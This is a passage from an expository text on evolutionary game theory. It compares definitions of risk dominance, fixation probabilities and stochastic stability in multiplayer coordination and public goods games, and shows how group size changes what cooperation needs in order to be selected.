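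Under the weights N-k, an average of one third of the co-players, or (N-1)/3, play A, as in pairs. With more than two players, however, A's payoff advantage is generally a curve, so its weighted average can differ from its value at x = 1/3.

Gokhale and Traulsen point out that, with more than two players, the position of the tipping point no longer determines whether a lone A mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. For example, a three-player game with gains of -1, -1 and 5.25 and another with gains of -1, 0.5 and 0.75 both have a single tipping point at 0.4. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the weighted gains sum to 0.25 in the first game and -1.25 in the second. A lone A mutant is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant in the first game and less likely in the second.

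A threshold for the tipping point does exist if the gain is the same negative number for every k below N-1, as in the all-or-nothing game. The weights from N down to 1 add up to N(N+1)/2, so the weighted sum is v - c·N(N+1)/2. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if v/c exceeds N(N+1)/2. Since the tipping point is (c/v)^(1/(N-1)), this is the same as

x* < {2/[N(N+1)]}^(1/(N-1)).

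This is Kurokawa and Ihara's generalisation of the one-third law. It gives 1/3 for pairs and about 0.51 for groups of five.

The formula also applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma among N players. Suppose reciprocators contribute c in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else has contributed, while defectors never contribute. If the group contains a defector, contributions end after the first round, and a reciprocator earns c - Fc/N less than it would have by defecting. If all N players are reciprocators, each also earns (F-1)c in every later round. This is an all-or-nothing game with a cost of c - Fc/N and a benefit of (R-1)(F-1)c, where R is the average number of rounds. For five players and F = 3, the cost is 0.4c and the benefit is 2(R-1)c. Reciprocity is therefore risk-dominant if the game lasts more than 2 rounds on average, and a lone reciprocator beats a neutral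 mutant if it lasts more than 4.

### Two comparisons in the five-player game

For five players in the all-or-nothing game, N(N+1)/2 is 15, so a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant only if v exceeds 15c, three times the threshold for risk dominance. For a lone defector, the weights are reversed, rising from 1 at k = 0 to 5 at k = 4, and the defector is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant only if v is below 3c. The table gives the result for a large population under weak selection.

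| Benefit v | Tipping point | Lone cooperator, compared with a neutral mutant | Lone defector, compared with a neutral mutant | Risk-dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c to 3c | 1 to 0.76 | Less likely to take over | More likely | Defection |
| 3c to 5c | 0.76 to 0.67 | Less likely | Less likely | Defection |
| 5c to 15c | 0.67 to 0.51 | Less likely | Less likely | Cooperation |
| Above 15c | Below 0.51 | More likely | Less likely | Cooperation |

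At v = 8c, cooperation is risk-dominant, but selection works against a lone mutant of either kind. In a population of 20 with c = 1 and β = 0.1, a lone cooperator has about a 2.7 per cent chance of taking over a population of defectors, and a lone defector has about a 1.6 per cent chance of taking over a population of cooperators. A neutral mutant would have a 5 per cent chance. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists entirely of cooperators about 62 per cent of the time.

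The comparison with a neutral mutant can depend on β even under the Fermi rule, but only in one direction. Wu and colleagues proved this for the Moran process with exponential fitness, and the proof is short. Let S_k be A's payoff advantage added up over states 1 to k. The fixation formula then reads

ρ_A = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(-β·S_k)),

with k running from 1 to Z-1. Plotted against β, each exponential is a straight line or curves upwards, and so does their sum. If the sum rises as β increases from zero, it must therefore keep rising, and ρ_A keeps falling. A mutant that is less likely to take over than a neutral one under weak selection is thus less likely at every intensity, and increasingly so. At v = 8c, no value of β can lift either mutant above 1/Z.

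A mutant that does better than a neutral one under weak selection may lose that advantage when selection is stronger. Wu and colleagues show that as selection intensity β increases, the mutant's fixation probability either rises steadily or rises to a single peak and then falls. In a population of 20, the exact condition for a lone cooperator to have a higher fixation probability than a neutral mutant under weak selection is v > 19c. With c = 1 and v = 24, cooperation is risk-dominant at any β, but the cooperator's fixation probability falls from about 5.1 per cent at β = 0.01, just above the neutral 5 per cent, to about 3.7 per cent at β = 0.1.

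### When both mutants do better than chance

The reverse can also happen, with both mutants more likely to take over than a neutral one. Gokhale and Traulsen note that this occurs when the sum with weights N-k is positive but the unweighted sum is negative. B is then more likely to take over than A. They add that this is impossible in two-player games.

That isn't true of all two-player games. Suppose that playing A instead of B gains 1 against a B partner and loses 1.5 against an A partner. The unweighted sum is -0.5, and the weighted sum is 2·1 - 1.5 = 0.5, so both conditions hold. If B's payoff is always 0, then in a population of 20 at β = 0.1, an A mutant has about a 5.9 per cent chance of taking over and a B mutant has about an 8.4 per cent chance, both above the neutral 5 per cent.

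This is a coexistence game, in which each strategy does better when it is rare. Under the replicator equation, the population would settle into a stable mixture with 40 per cent A players. In large populations under weak selection, a single mutant of either strategy is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant in any two-player coexistence game whose stable mixture has between one third and two thirds A players. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* also reports fixation probabilities above neutral in symmetric coexistence games, in a model where the population size varies.

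Gokhale and Traulsen's remark is correct for two-player coordination games, where both mutants could beat a neutral one only if the tipping point were both below one third and above two thirds. It also holds in larger groups if the gains change sign only once, from negative to positive. If the sum with weights N-k is positive, replacing these weights with k+1, the weights for a B mutant, gives the positive gains more weight relative to the negative ones. A's advantage therefore remains positive, and the B mutant does worse than a neutral one.

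With three players, the gains in a coordination game can change sign only once, so a counterexample needs at least four players. One counterexample has gains of -1, 4, -4 and 1. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 give A a total of 1, and by symmetry B also has a total of 1 when B is the mutant. Both uniform outcomes are stable against a lone deviator, but the tipping points are at about 8 and 92 per cent, with a stable mixture at 50 per cent between them. A mutant's strategy can reach 8 per cent of the population only by chance. Selection then moves it towards 50 per cent, and in a finite population chance can take it from there to fixation.

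## Do other definitions of risk dominance agree when there are many players?

Harsanyi and Selten introduced risk dominance as part of a theory of how rational players settle on an equilibrium, and other game theorists later derived similar criteria in different ways. In symmetric games between two players with two strategies each, the main criteria all select the strategy that invades more easily in a large population, but with more than two players they can select different strategies.

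The disagreement is easy to measure in the five-player all-or-nothing game. A cooperator always pays c but receives v only if all four co-players cooperate. If a player thinks this will happen with probability P, cooperating is the better choice when P·v exceeds c, or when v/c exceeds 1/P. Most definitions of risk dominance amount to different values of P. Frankel (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games*, shows that seven theories of equilibrium selection share this form, in which a player chooses the best reply to a fixed distribution of the number of others who take part. Frankel calls the distribution "fictional beliefs" because it need not match what the players believe or what the others do.

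Two of the seven theories are extreme cases. If players are sure that everyone else will cooperate, P is 1 and they cooperate whenever v exceeds c. If they are sure that nobody else will, P is 0 and they never cooperate. Economists use the pessimistic assumption when they design incentive schemes to rule out the bad equilibrium.

### Losses from deviating alone

For two players, Harsanyi and Selten compare what each player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. They multiply the two players' losses and select the equilibrium with the larger product, known as the Nash product because John Nash used it in his theory of bargaining. In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so A risk-dominates B if

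a_1 - b_1 > b_0 - a_0.

This is again the condition a_0 + a_1 > b_0 + b_1. In the two-player all-or-nothing game, a deviator loses v - c by leaving the cooperative equilibrium and c by leaving the non-cooperative one, so cooperation is risk-dominant if v exceeds 2c.

The obvious way to extend the definition to N players is to multiply N losses instead of two. Then (v-c)^N exceeds c^N whenever v exceeds 2c, regardless of group size. The economist Werner Güth proposed a rule in 1990 that leads to the same result. A player who is unsure which equilibrium will occur picks one co-player and assumes that all the others will do whatever that person does, which reduces the game to two players. Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat counterintuitive that the number of players makes no difference, and report that Güth himself thought this kind of rule might miss something important.

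### Harsanyi and Selten's rule for larger groups

Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance for larger groups differently. Their method calculates what players would expect of one another before knowing which equilibrium will occur, then adjusts these expectations until they are consistent with an equilibrium.

The initial expectations come from an outside observer, who assumes that each player believes the others will all cooperate with some probability p and will otherwise all defect. Each player chooses the best reply to this belief. The observer treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely and assumes that different players' values are independent.

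Write q for c/v. A player cooperates if p exceeds q, so the observer expects each player to cooperate with probability 1-q, independently of the others. The players then adopt this forecast as their own. For five players, the chance that all four co-players cooperate is therefore (1-q)^4, and cooperation is the best reply if

(1-q)^4 > q.

If v is 4c, each player cooperates with probability 0.75, and the probability that all four co-players cooperate is 0.32. The expected benefit is then about 1.27c, which is more than the cost. If v is 3c, the expected benefit is about 0.59c, which is less than the cost. The two sides of the condition are equal at q ≈ 0.276, so Harsanyi and Selten's rule selects cooperation if v/c exceeds about 3.6.

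The adjustment, which they call the tracing procedure, changes nothing in this case. It starts with everyone replying to the forecast, then gradually replaces the forecast with what the other players are actually choosing. Because the game is symmetric, everyone has the same best reply at the start. If that reply is to cooperate, the other players' choices make cooperation even more attractive than the forecast did, so nobody has a reason to change.

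However, the treatment of co-players is inconsistent. Each player first assumes that the others will move together, but the forecast treats them as independent. If the forecast also assumed that they move together, the chance that all four cooperate would be 1-q instead of (1-q)^4, and the threshold would fall back to 2c. Van Damme and Carlsson trace the disagreement among the selection theories to this kind of assumption about how closely the opponents' beliefs or strategies are correlated.

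Harsanyi and Selten's full theory ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance, so it selects cooperation in this game whenever v exceeds c, regardless of the threshold of 3.6. Harsanyi dropped this ranking in 1995 and took risk dominance as the relevant criterion.

### Slightly different information

*Global games and equilibrium selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) derives players' uncertainty from what they observe instead of assuming a particular form. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small error. The analysis covers two players, and Carlsson and van Damme's paper on stag hunts extends it to N players.

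Suppose that five people hunt a stag, which gives each a payoff of 1 if all take part. The value of a hare depends on how many hares are in the forest. Each hunter estimates this value with a small error, independent of the other hunters' errors. Before they make their estimates, all values in a range that extends below 0 and above 1 are equally likely.

A hunter whose estimate is above 1 hunts hare, whatever the others do. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 1, the other four will all hunt stag only if their estimates are all lower. Each of the five hunters is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the probability that the other four all hunt stag is at most one fifth. Stag hunting is then worth no more than 0.2, and the hunter prefers hare. The same reasoning applies to hunters with estimates slightly below 1, who know that anyone with a higher estimate will hunt hare. Repeating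 it for lower and lower estimates shows that everyone with an estimate above 0.2 hunts hare. A similar argument, starting from hunters who believe that a hare is worth less than nothing and working upwards, shows that everyone with an estimate below 0.2 hunts stag.

The value of a hare corresponds to c/v, so players cooperate if v exceeds 5c. The size of the errors doesn't matter, as long as there are some.

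For a hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off, the number of co-players with lower estimates is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. In a general game, such a player gives every gain from switching a_k - b_k the same weight and chooses A if Σa_k exceeds Σb_k. This is the large-population rule that Gokhale and Traulsen obtained from invasion probabilities, although their model contains no reasoning at all. (The equal weights describe only the player at the cut-off. A hunter whose estimate is well below it is almost certain that the others will hunt stag too.)

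Van Damme and Carlsson's proof requires that the payoff from the risky action never falls as more players take it. According to Frankel, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found a unique cut-off under a different condition, that the gain from switching changes sign only once. Frankel's version allows this gain to be zero over a range. In *Monotone Global Games*, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) extend the method to games with any finite number of players and actions, using p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player believes with probability at least p that the others will play their part.

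Equal weights also arise when players look ahead. In a model by Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama, people can change their strategy only at random moments and foresee how the population will develop. Suppose everyone plays B but is expected to switch to A at the next opportunity. If time is measured in average intervals between revisions, the share of A players at time t is 1 - e^(-t). A player who switches now is still committed to A at time t with probability e^(-t), which is also the rate at which the share of A players is then growing. Every share from 0 to 1 therefore counts equally for this player, and if they hardly discount the future, switching to A is better than staying with B when Σa_k exceeds Σb_k. Kojima (2006), in *Risk-dominance and perfect foresight dynamics in N-player games*, proves for a broad class of games that the expectation of everyone switching to a strategy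 is self-fulfilling exactly when that strategy is "u-dominant", a generalisation of risk dominance.

The result for global games depends on the kind of uncertainty. In Van Damme and Carlsson's model, the hunters estimate the same quantity, so a hunter who sees many hares expects the others to see many too. They also consider hunters who each come across a hare independently with a small probability ε, which is closer to Rousseau's story of a hare that passes within one hunter's reach. Hunters who meet no hare can then keep to the stag hunt if

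(1-ε)^(N-1) ≥ c/v,

where c is the effort of hunting. With five hunters and v = 2c, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is below about 16 per cent, although the threshold for shared uncertainty is v = 5c. An equilibrium in which nobody hunts stag exists too, so this version does not solve the selection problem. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty depends on the situation being modelled. They also left open whether their N-player result would survive other assumptions about how the errors are distributed, which make no difference with two players.

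### Rare mistakes

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) studied a population in which players adjust towards the better strategy but occasionally make mistakes. In Frankel's version for N players, Z individuals meet in random groups each period, and more of them play the strategy with the higher payoff in the next period. Each player also has a small chance of choosing at random.

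If mistakes are rare, a population in which everyone defects stays that way until enough people cooperate by mistake in the same period to push it past the tipping point x*. This takes about x*·Z mistakes, and going from full cooperation back to full defection takes about (1-x*)·Z. The probability of m simultaneous mistakes is roughly proportional to the mth power of the mistake rate. As the rate approaches zero, the transition that needs fewer mistakes becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the other, so the population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate does.

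With one tipping point, the stochastically stable equilibrium is therefore the one with the larger basin of attraction. In the five-player game, the tipping point is (c/v)^(1/4), which is below one half if v exceeds 16c. Frankel expresses the same rule through fictional beliefs, in which each co-player decides by tossing a coin, so all four cooperate with probability 1/16.

Kim (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games*, extended the model from pairs to groups of any size, assuming that participating never becomes less attractive as more others participate. Frankel shows that it is enough for the gains to change sign once. A theory of deliberation can also give the same threshold. In 1989, Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed comparing equilibria by the highest probability of deviation by each co-player at which a player would still keep to the equilibrium. This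 comparison also selects the best reply to co-players who toss coins, and so gives 16c.

Gokhale and Traulsen note that for pairs, the mistake model agrees with the invasion criterion even in small populations. In larger groups, the two can select opposite outcomes. Suppose v is 10c and 100 people play in groups of five. The tipping point is 0.56, so it takes about 56 simultaneous mistakes to escape universal defection but only about 44 to escape universal cooperation. Defection is therefore stochastically stable, even though cooperation is risk-dominant by the invasion criterion.

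The models differ in how a population moves against the payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, people are more likely to copy a less successful player if the difference in payoffs is small, so the size of the payoff advantage affects the odds of crossing the tipping point. In the model with rare mistakes, every step against the payoffs is a mistake, and mistakes are equally likely however much they lower the player's payoff, so only the number of steps matters. Raising the selection intensity β does not make the two criteria agree, because the invasion threshold in a large population is 5c at every β.

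The outcome predicted for rare mistakes may also take too long to occur to be relevant. If each of the 100 players errs independently 1 per cent of the time, 44 of them should err in the same round less than once in 10^50 rounds. Over any realistic period, the population would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first. Maruta and Okada (2006), in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, cite work by Glenn Ellison in which the wait is much shorter because players interact only with their neighbours. They also cite several studies in which the selected equilibrium depends on whether mistakes are equally likely in every state of the population.

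### Young's model has a different threshold

With more than two players, Peyton Young's 1993 model does not always select the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction. Many accounts group it with the 1993 model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob because both use rare mistakes and both select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two strategies.

In Young's adaptive play model, each of the N positions in the game has its own player. Before each round, every player samples s past rounds and chooses the best reply to what the others did in them. Maruta and Okada count the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium when players see who chose what in each sampled round.

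In the five-player all-or-nothing game, where q is again c/v, a player stops cooperating after seeing at least one co-player defect in more than a share 1-q of the sampled rounds. One player can cause this by repeatedly defecting by mistake, about (1-q)·s times. The other four then defect, and the first player follows once those defections appear in the sample.

A player stops defecting only after seeing all four co-players cooperate in more than a share q of the rounds. If only four players cooperate by mistake, they convince the fifth but not one another, since each of them sees the fifth defecting. Convincing everyone with the fewest mistakes requires all five to cooperate by mistake in the same rounds, which takes about 5q·s mistakes. Cooperation is therefore stochastically stable if 5q is less than 1-q, that is, if v exceeds 6c.

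With v = 10c and samples of 20 rounds, leaving universal cooperation takes about 18 mistakes and leaving universal defection takes about 10. So Young's model selects cooperation in a game where Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model selects defection.

Adaptive play can also fail to select an equilibrium. Maruta and Okada examine a unanimity game, in which a group can adopt either of two policies, but only if everyone votes for it. If A is worth more than B to everyone, Kim's model selects A. In adaptive play with five players, both equilibria are stochastically stable even if A is worth up to three times as much as B. If one person votes against the others in every sampled round, neither policy can pass, so the rest are indifferent and may switch. It therefore takes s mistakes to leave either equilibrium, whatever the policies are worth. In groups of N, both equilibria are stochastically stable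 as long as neither policy is worth more than N-2 times the other. With three players, the policies must be worth the same. With four, one can be worth up to twice as much as the other, and the range widens as the group grows.

Under random matching in a single population, nobody expects to face exactly one deviator every time, because if one person among a hundred deviates, most groups contain no deviator. In adaptive play, the deviator can come from the same position in every round. *Stochastically stable equilibria in n-person binary coordination games* (Maruta and Okada, 2012) concludes that adaptive play depends sharply on which strategy is the best reply to each exact combination of choices, a detail that random matching averages out. Their *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* finds that the payoffs in almost evenly split groups notably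 influence the outcome, unless the losses from deviating are far larger at one equilibrium than at the other.

### Risk dominance and the larger basin

The table gives the value of v/c above which each approach selects cooperation in the all-or-nothing game. The invasion threshold is for a large population.

| Approach | Probability that all four co-players cooperate | Two players | Five players |
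|---|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 1 - c/v | 2 | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's beliefs | (1 - c/v)^4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Global game; invasion probabilities | 1/5 | 2 | 5 |
| Adaptive play (Young) | No single value | 2 | 6 |
| Rare mistakes in one population (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) | 1/16 | 2 | 16 |

If v is between 5c and 16c, cooperation is risk-dominant in the invasion sense but has the smaller basin of attraction. In other games, a strategy can have the larger basin without being risk-dominant in that sense. Suppose that switching from B to A lowers a player's payoff by 6 if none of the four co-players plays A, and raises it by 1 if at least one does. The expected advantage of A is then 1 - 7(1-x)^4, which is positive for every x above about 0.39, so A has the larger basin. But the five payoff changes, one for each possible number of co-players playing A, add up to -2, so B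 is risk-dominant in the invasion sense. Some papers define risk dominance by the size of the basin, so a result for more than two players is ambiguous until the definition is known.

The definitions do agree in one important case, when each additional A player among the co-players raises the gain from switching by the same amount. Only the average number of A players then matters, and the definitions based on deviation losses, Harsanyi and Selten's beliefs, equal weights and coin tosses all give the same condition for any number of players, that x* is below one half.

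In other games, the disagreement can persist in very large groups, and the order of the thresholds can change. Van Damme and Carlsson give formulas for hunts in which the chance of success rises with the share of people who take part. If the chance equals the square of that share, and a successful hunt is worth 1 to each participant, Harsanyi and Selten's rule favours stag when a hare is worth less than about 0.38. The threshold is 0.33 with equal weights and 0.25 with coin tosses. If the chance equals the square root of the share instead, the thresholds are 0.62, 0.67 and 0.71. Of the three rules, Harsanyi and Selten's therefore favours stag most when a good chance of success requires nearly everyone, and least when a few hunters are enough.

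### Which definition suits which players

Harsanyi and Selten's rule is meant for people who face a game once, know the payoffs and can rely only on reasoning about one another. These players need some assumption about what the others expect, and the rule provides one. But changing the assumption about whether co-players move together shifts the threshold from 3.6c to 2c, and the payoffs don't determine which assumption is right. Van Damme and Carlsson regard the rule as somewhat ad hoc for this reason.

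A global game better describes people who judge a common fact separately, such as investors deciding whether a project is sound enough to join. Their beliefs about one another then follow from their information. However, the argument requires players to follow long chains of reasoning about what others think that others think. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau's hunters, who gave no thought even to the next day, did not reason this way. Players must also consider it possible that they are in an extreme case, where one action is best whatever the others do.

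For populations that learn by imitation, the choice between 5c and 16c depends on how reliably people copy the more successful strategy. Frankel's version of the mistake model requires only that the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common in every period, not that anyone calculates a best reply, so it also covers imitators who can tell accurately which strategy has the higher average payoff. If people instead sometimes copy someone with a lower payoff, as under the Fermi rule, the invasion criterion applies, and the strategy with the smaller basin can prevail.

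## How does group size change what cooperation needs in order to be selected?

In many games of cooperation, every member of a group receives a benefit G(k) when k members cooperate, and each cooperator incurs a cost c. In such a game with N players, cooperation is risk-dominant when full cooperation is worth more than Nc to each member.

### The rule for a shared benefit

A player with k cooperating co-players gets G(k+1) - c by cooperating and G(k) by defecting, so the gain from switching is G(k+1) - G(k) - c. The large-population rule adds these gains for every k from 0 to N-1. G(1) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every other value of G between the first and the last. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant if

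G(N) - G(0) > N·c.

In a population of Z individuals, the exact condition becomes

G(N) - G(0) > N·c·(Z-1)/(Z-N).

Universal cooperation is better for everyone than universal defection when G(N) - G(0) exceeds c. For cooperation to be risk-dominant, the difference must exceed Nc, because each cooperator bears the full cost of contributing but receives only one member's share of the benefit. In a group of 20, if full cooperation gives each member a benefit of 19c, the total benefit is 380c and the total cost is 20c, but defection is still risk-dominant.

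The required number M appears in neither condition because the criterion gives equal weight to every switch as a group of defectors changes to cooperation one player at a time. Each player who switches pays c and gains whatever the switch adds to the common benefit. The benefit may appear all at once with a single switch or grow evenly with each one, but the total is the same.

The required number also has no effect on the ratio of the two invasion probabilities, although it affects the probabilities themselves. In the earlier all-or-nothing example with five players, a population of 20 and v = 8c, a lone cooperator has a 2.7 per cent chance of taking over and a lone defector has a 1.6 per cent chance. If the same benefit grows evenly with each cooperator, the chances are 6.3 and 3.8 per cent. In the small-mutation limit, the population cooperates about 62 per cent of the time in both cases,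 but it switches between the two states more than twice as often when the benefit grows evenly.

By contrast, the equilibria depend on how the benefit grows with the number of cooperators. Peña and colleagues classify games with a constant cost by the shape of G. If each additional cooperator adds more benefit than the one before, the game has at most one tipping point and no stable mixture. If each adds less, it has at most one stable mixture and no tipping point. An S-shaped benefit, which grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, can produce both.

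### Who pays, and when

The condition for cooperation to be selected doesn't depend on the required number of cooperators, M, only if a cooperator's cost is the same whatever the others do. Peña and colleagues also discuss games in which cooperators split a total cost, pay only if the group reaches the required number, or pay only if it falls short. For a fixed benefit v that appears once M players cooperate, adding up the gains gives a different condition for each of these arrangements.

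| Cost to cooperators | Cooperation is risk-dominant if v exceeds | 5 of 10 needed | All 10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each always pays c | N·c | 10c | 10c |
| Each pays c only if the group succeeds | (N-M+1)·c | 6c | c |
| Each pays c only if the group fails | (M-1)·c | 4c | 9c |
| They share a total cost of c | c·[(M-1)/M + 1/M + 1/(M+1) + ... + 1/N] | 1.6c | c |

(In the last row, each cooperator loses c/M if the group falls short.) Refunding cooperators after a failure helps most when everyone must cooperate to produce the benefit. With the refund, a cooperator loses nothing if someone else defects, so cooperation is risk-dominant in a group of any size whenever v exceeds c. If five cooperators out of ten are enough, a refund helps less, because players can still avoid the cost by leaving the work to others.

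### More players with the same benefit

If the benefit to each member doesn't change with group size, the minimum benefit needed for cooperation to be selected rises in proportion to N. In the all-or-nothing game, where everyone must cooperate, cooperation becomes risk-dominant at v = N·c. The tipping point at that benefit is (1/N)^(1/(N-1)). The table gives its value and the benefits needed to meet two other standards in a large population. The comparison with a neutral mutant assumes weak selection.

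| Group size | Borderline for risk dominance | Tipping point at that borderline | Lone cooperator beats a neutral mutant above | Tipping point falls to one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2c | 0.50 | 3c | 2c |
| 5 | 5c | 0.67 | 15c | 16c |
| 10 | 10c | 0.77 | 55c | 512c |
| 20 | 20c | 0.85 | 210c | 524,288c |

A strategy on the borderline of risk dominance has exactly half of the starting shares in its basin of attraction when players interact in pairs, but only 15 per cent in groups of 20, and the proportion approaches zero as groups grow. How much harder larger groups make cooperation therefore depends on the standard used. The benefit needed for risk dominance rises in proportion to group size, while the benefit needed for a lone cooperator to do better than chance rises roughly with the square of group size. To keep half of the starting shares in the cooperative basin, the benefit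 must double with each extra player.

The factor (Z-1)/(Z-N) raises the benefit cooperation needs in order to be selected when groups make up a large part of the population. With 100 individuals, the required benefit rises from 5c to 5.2c for groups of five, from 20c to about 25c for groups of 20, and from 50c to 99c for groups of 50. If the group is the whole population, no benefit is large enough.

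Cooperation depends on population size in the same way in repeated games. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) examines which cooperative strategies can resist invasion by every other strategy in a repeated public goods game. The range of such strategies generally shrinks as the number of players grows, and is very small when the game includes the whole population. If the population is much larger than the group, however, some such strategies always exist, even in very large groups, provided that players punish defection strongly enough. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) studies players who respond to what their co-players did in the previous round. It reports that, for a given group size, cooperation establishes itself more easily in larger populations and needs fewer expected rounds.

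### Benefits that grow with the group

Larger groups can also make cooperation easier. Under the rule, this happens when each member's benefit from full cooperation grows faster than the number of members. Whether it does depends on how the additional members affect the group. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* (Broom, Pattni and Rychtář, 2018) compares games across group sizes using a framework in which an additional defector always harms the existing members, while an additional cooperator may help or harm them.

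The effect of group size can reverse in a game that Peña and colleagues discuss, taken from earlier work by Hauert and others. The first contribution gives each member Fc/N, and every further contribution is worth w times the one before. Suppose that F = 3, w = 1.2 and the population is large. Cooperation is then risk-dominant if full cooperation brings each member more than N·c. This holds in groups of up to four, because few people share each contribution. In groups of 5 to 15, the benefit to each member still rises with every additional player but stays below N·c, so defection is risk-dominant. With ten players, for example, the benefit is about 7.8c, which is less than the required 10c. From 16 players upwards, the growing value of later contributions raises the benefit above N·c, and cooperation is risk-dominant again.

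A long-standing argument holds that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in large groups, because the cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction shrinks quickly as groups grow. Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, dispute it and claim that larger groups can favour cooperation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma between reciprocators and defectors shows when such a claim holds. As in any all-or-nothing game, the benefit of sustained cooperation must exceed N times the cost of a failed attempt. With R rounds on average, this means

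(R-1)·(F-1) > N-F, or R > (N-1)/(F-1).

If F stays fixed, larger groups need longer games for cooperation to be selected, because more people share the return on each contribution. At F = 3, the minimum is 2 rounds for five players, 4.5 for ten and 9.5 for twenty. The result is different if a contribution is worth a fixed amount to every member regardless of group size, as a warning call might be, because F then grows in proportion to N. The table assumes that the population is large and that each member receives 0.6 for every unit contributed, so F = 0.6N.

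| Group size | Rounds needed for reciprocity to be risk-dominant | Rounds needed for a lone reciprocator to beat a neutral mutant | Tipping point with 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.75 |

Under these assumptions, larger groups always help reciprocity become risk-dominant, although each additional member matters less. The number of rounds needed for a lone reciprocator to be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant falls only until groups reach four players. It then rises, because reciprocity must spread further before groups consist entirely of reciprocators. In groups of 20 that play ten rounds, three quarters of the possible starting shares of reciprocators lead to universal defection, yet under weak selection a lone reciprocator is still more likely to take over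 than a neutral mutant. A shrinking basin of attraction therefore doesn't mean reciprocity can't emerge. But larger groups favour reciprocity only if the return to each member doesn't fall too much as the group grows.

These calculations also assume that reciprocators stop contributing after a single defection. In *Evolution of groupwise cooperation*, Kurokawa, Wakano and Ihara study reciprocators who differ in how many defections they tolerate. Less tolerant players withdraw from defectors sooner, but more tolerant players are better at sustaining cooperation when a few defectors are present. Under the sum rule, tolerance makes risk dominance harder to achieve because tolerated defectors keep receiving benefits without contributing. For five players with F = 3, reciprocators who tolerate one defector per round need 3 rounds instead of 2 to be risk-dominant, and those who tolerate two are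 never risk-dominant.

### A pot that pays out only above a minimum

In the N-person stag hunt of Pacheco and colleagues, a group needs at least M cooperators to produce a benefit, which grows as more people contribute. If k players cooperate and k is at least M, every member receives kFc/N. Otherwise, the contributions are lost. Full cooperation gives each member Fc before costs, so cooperation is risk-dominant in a large population if F exceeds N, whatever the value of M.

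The equilibria, however, depend on M. In a large population, a cooperator's expected advantage over a defector is

(Fc/N)·R(x) - c,

where R(x) is the probability that at least M co-players cooperate, plus M times the probability that exactly M-1 do. The second term represents the groups in which one more contributor releases the whole pot. R(x) is largest when the share of cooperators is M/N. In groups of ten with M = 5, its maximum is about 1.73, so cooperators never do better than defectors if F is below about 5.8.

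If F lies between 5.8 and 10, there are two interior equilibria, a tipping point below M/N and a stable mixture above M/N. At F = 8, for example, cooperation dies out if fewer than about 35 per cent of the population cooperate at the start. Otherwise, the share of cooperators settles at about 71 per cent. If F exceeds 10, the stable mixture disappears and any population that starts above the tipping point moves to universal cooperation.

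Raising the required number of contributors, M, makes a stable mixture possible at lower returns. With ten players, the minimum F is about 8.6 if two must contribute and 3.5 if eight must, because the pot is larger when it pays out. But a higher M raises the tipping point. With five players and F = 6, the tipping point rises from 0.15 at M = 2 to 0.29 at M = 3, 0.45 at M = 4 and 0.64 at M = 5. Cooperation is risk-dominant by the same margin in all four games.

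When M is below N, universal cooperation is stable in a large population only if F exceeds N, which is also the condition for risk dominance. If everyone must contribute (M = N), universal cooperation is stable once F exceeds 1 but still risk-dominant only if F exceeds N. Much of the conflict between efficiency and risk dominance in this all-or-nothing game therefore occurs at values of F too low to keep universal cooperation stable if some members could defect without making the group fail.

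Pacheco and colleagues also varied the size of the population, with groups of ten, M = 5 and F = 12. In a population of ten, cooperators always do worse. In a population of 20, they do better only when about half the population cooperates. With 40 individuals, the game has a single tipping point, as it does in a large population. But cooperation is risk-dominant only above 55 individuals, according to the exact condition F > N(Z-1)/(Z-N). Pacheco and colleagues derived the same figure for a game with no required number, where selection is neutral at this population size. The figure is the same for every M because the sum does not depend on M.

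### The risk of collective failure

In some collective problems, cooperation prevents a loss instead of producing a gain. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models this situation with climate agreements in mind. Each player starts with an endowment, and cooperators contribute a fraction c of theirs. If fewer than M of the N players contribute, there is a probability r that everyone loses what they have left. If at least M contribute, everyone keeps it.

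The benefit of success, measured in endowments, is r, the expected loss it prevents. In a large population, universal cooperation is therefore risk-dominant over universal defection if r exceeds N·c. In groups of six with a contribution of 10 per cent, the risk of disaster must exceed 60 per cent. In the population of 50 that Santos and Pacheco use, it must exceed about 67 per cent.

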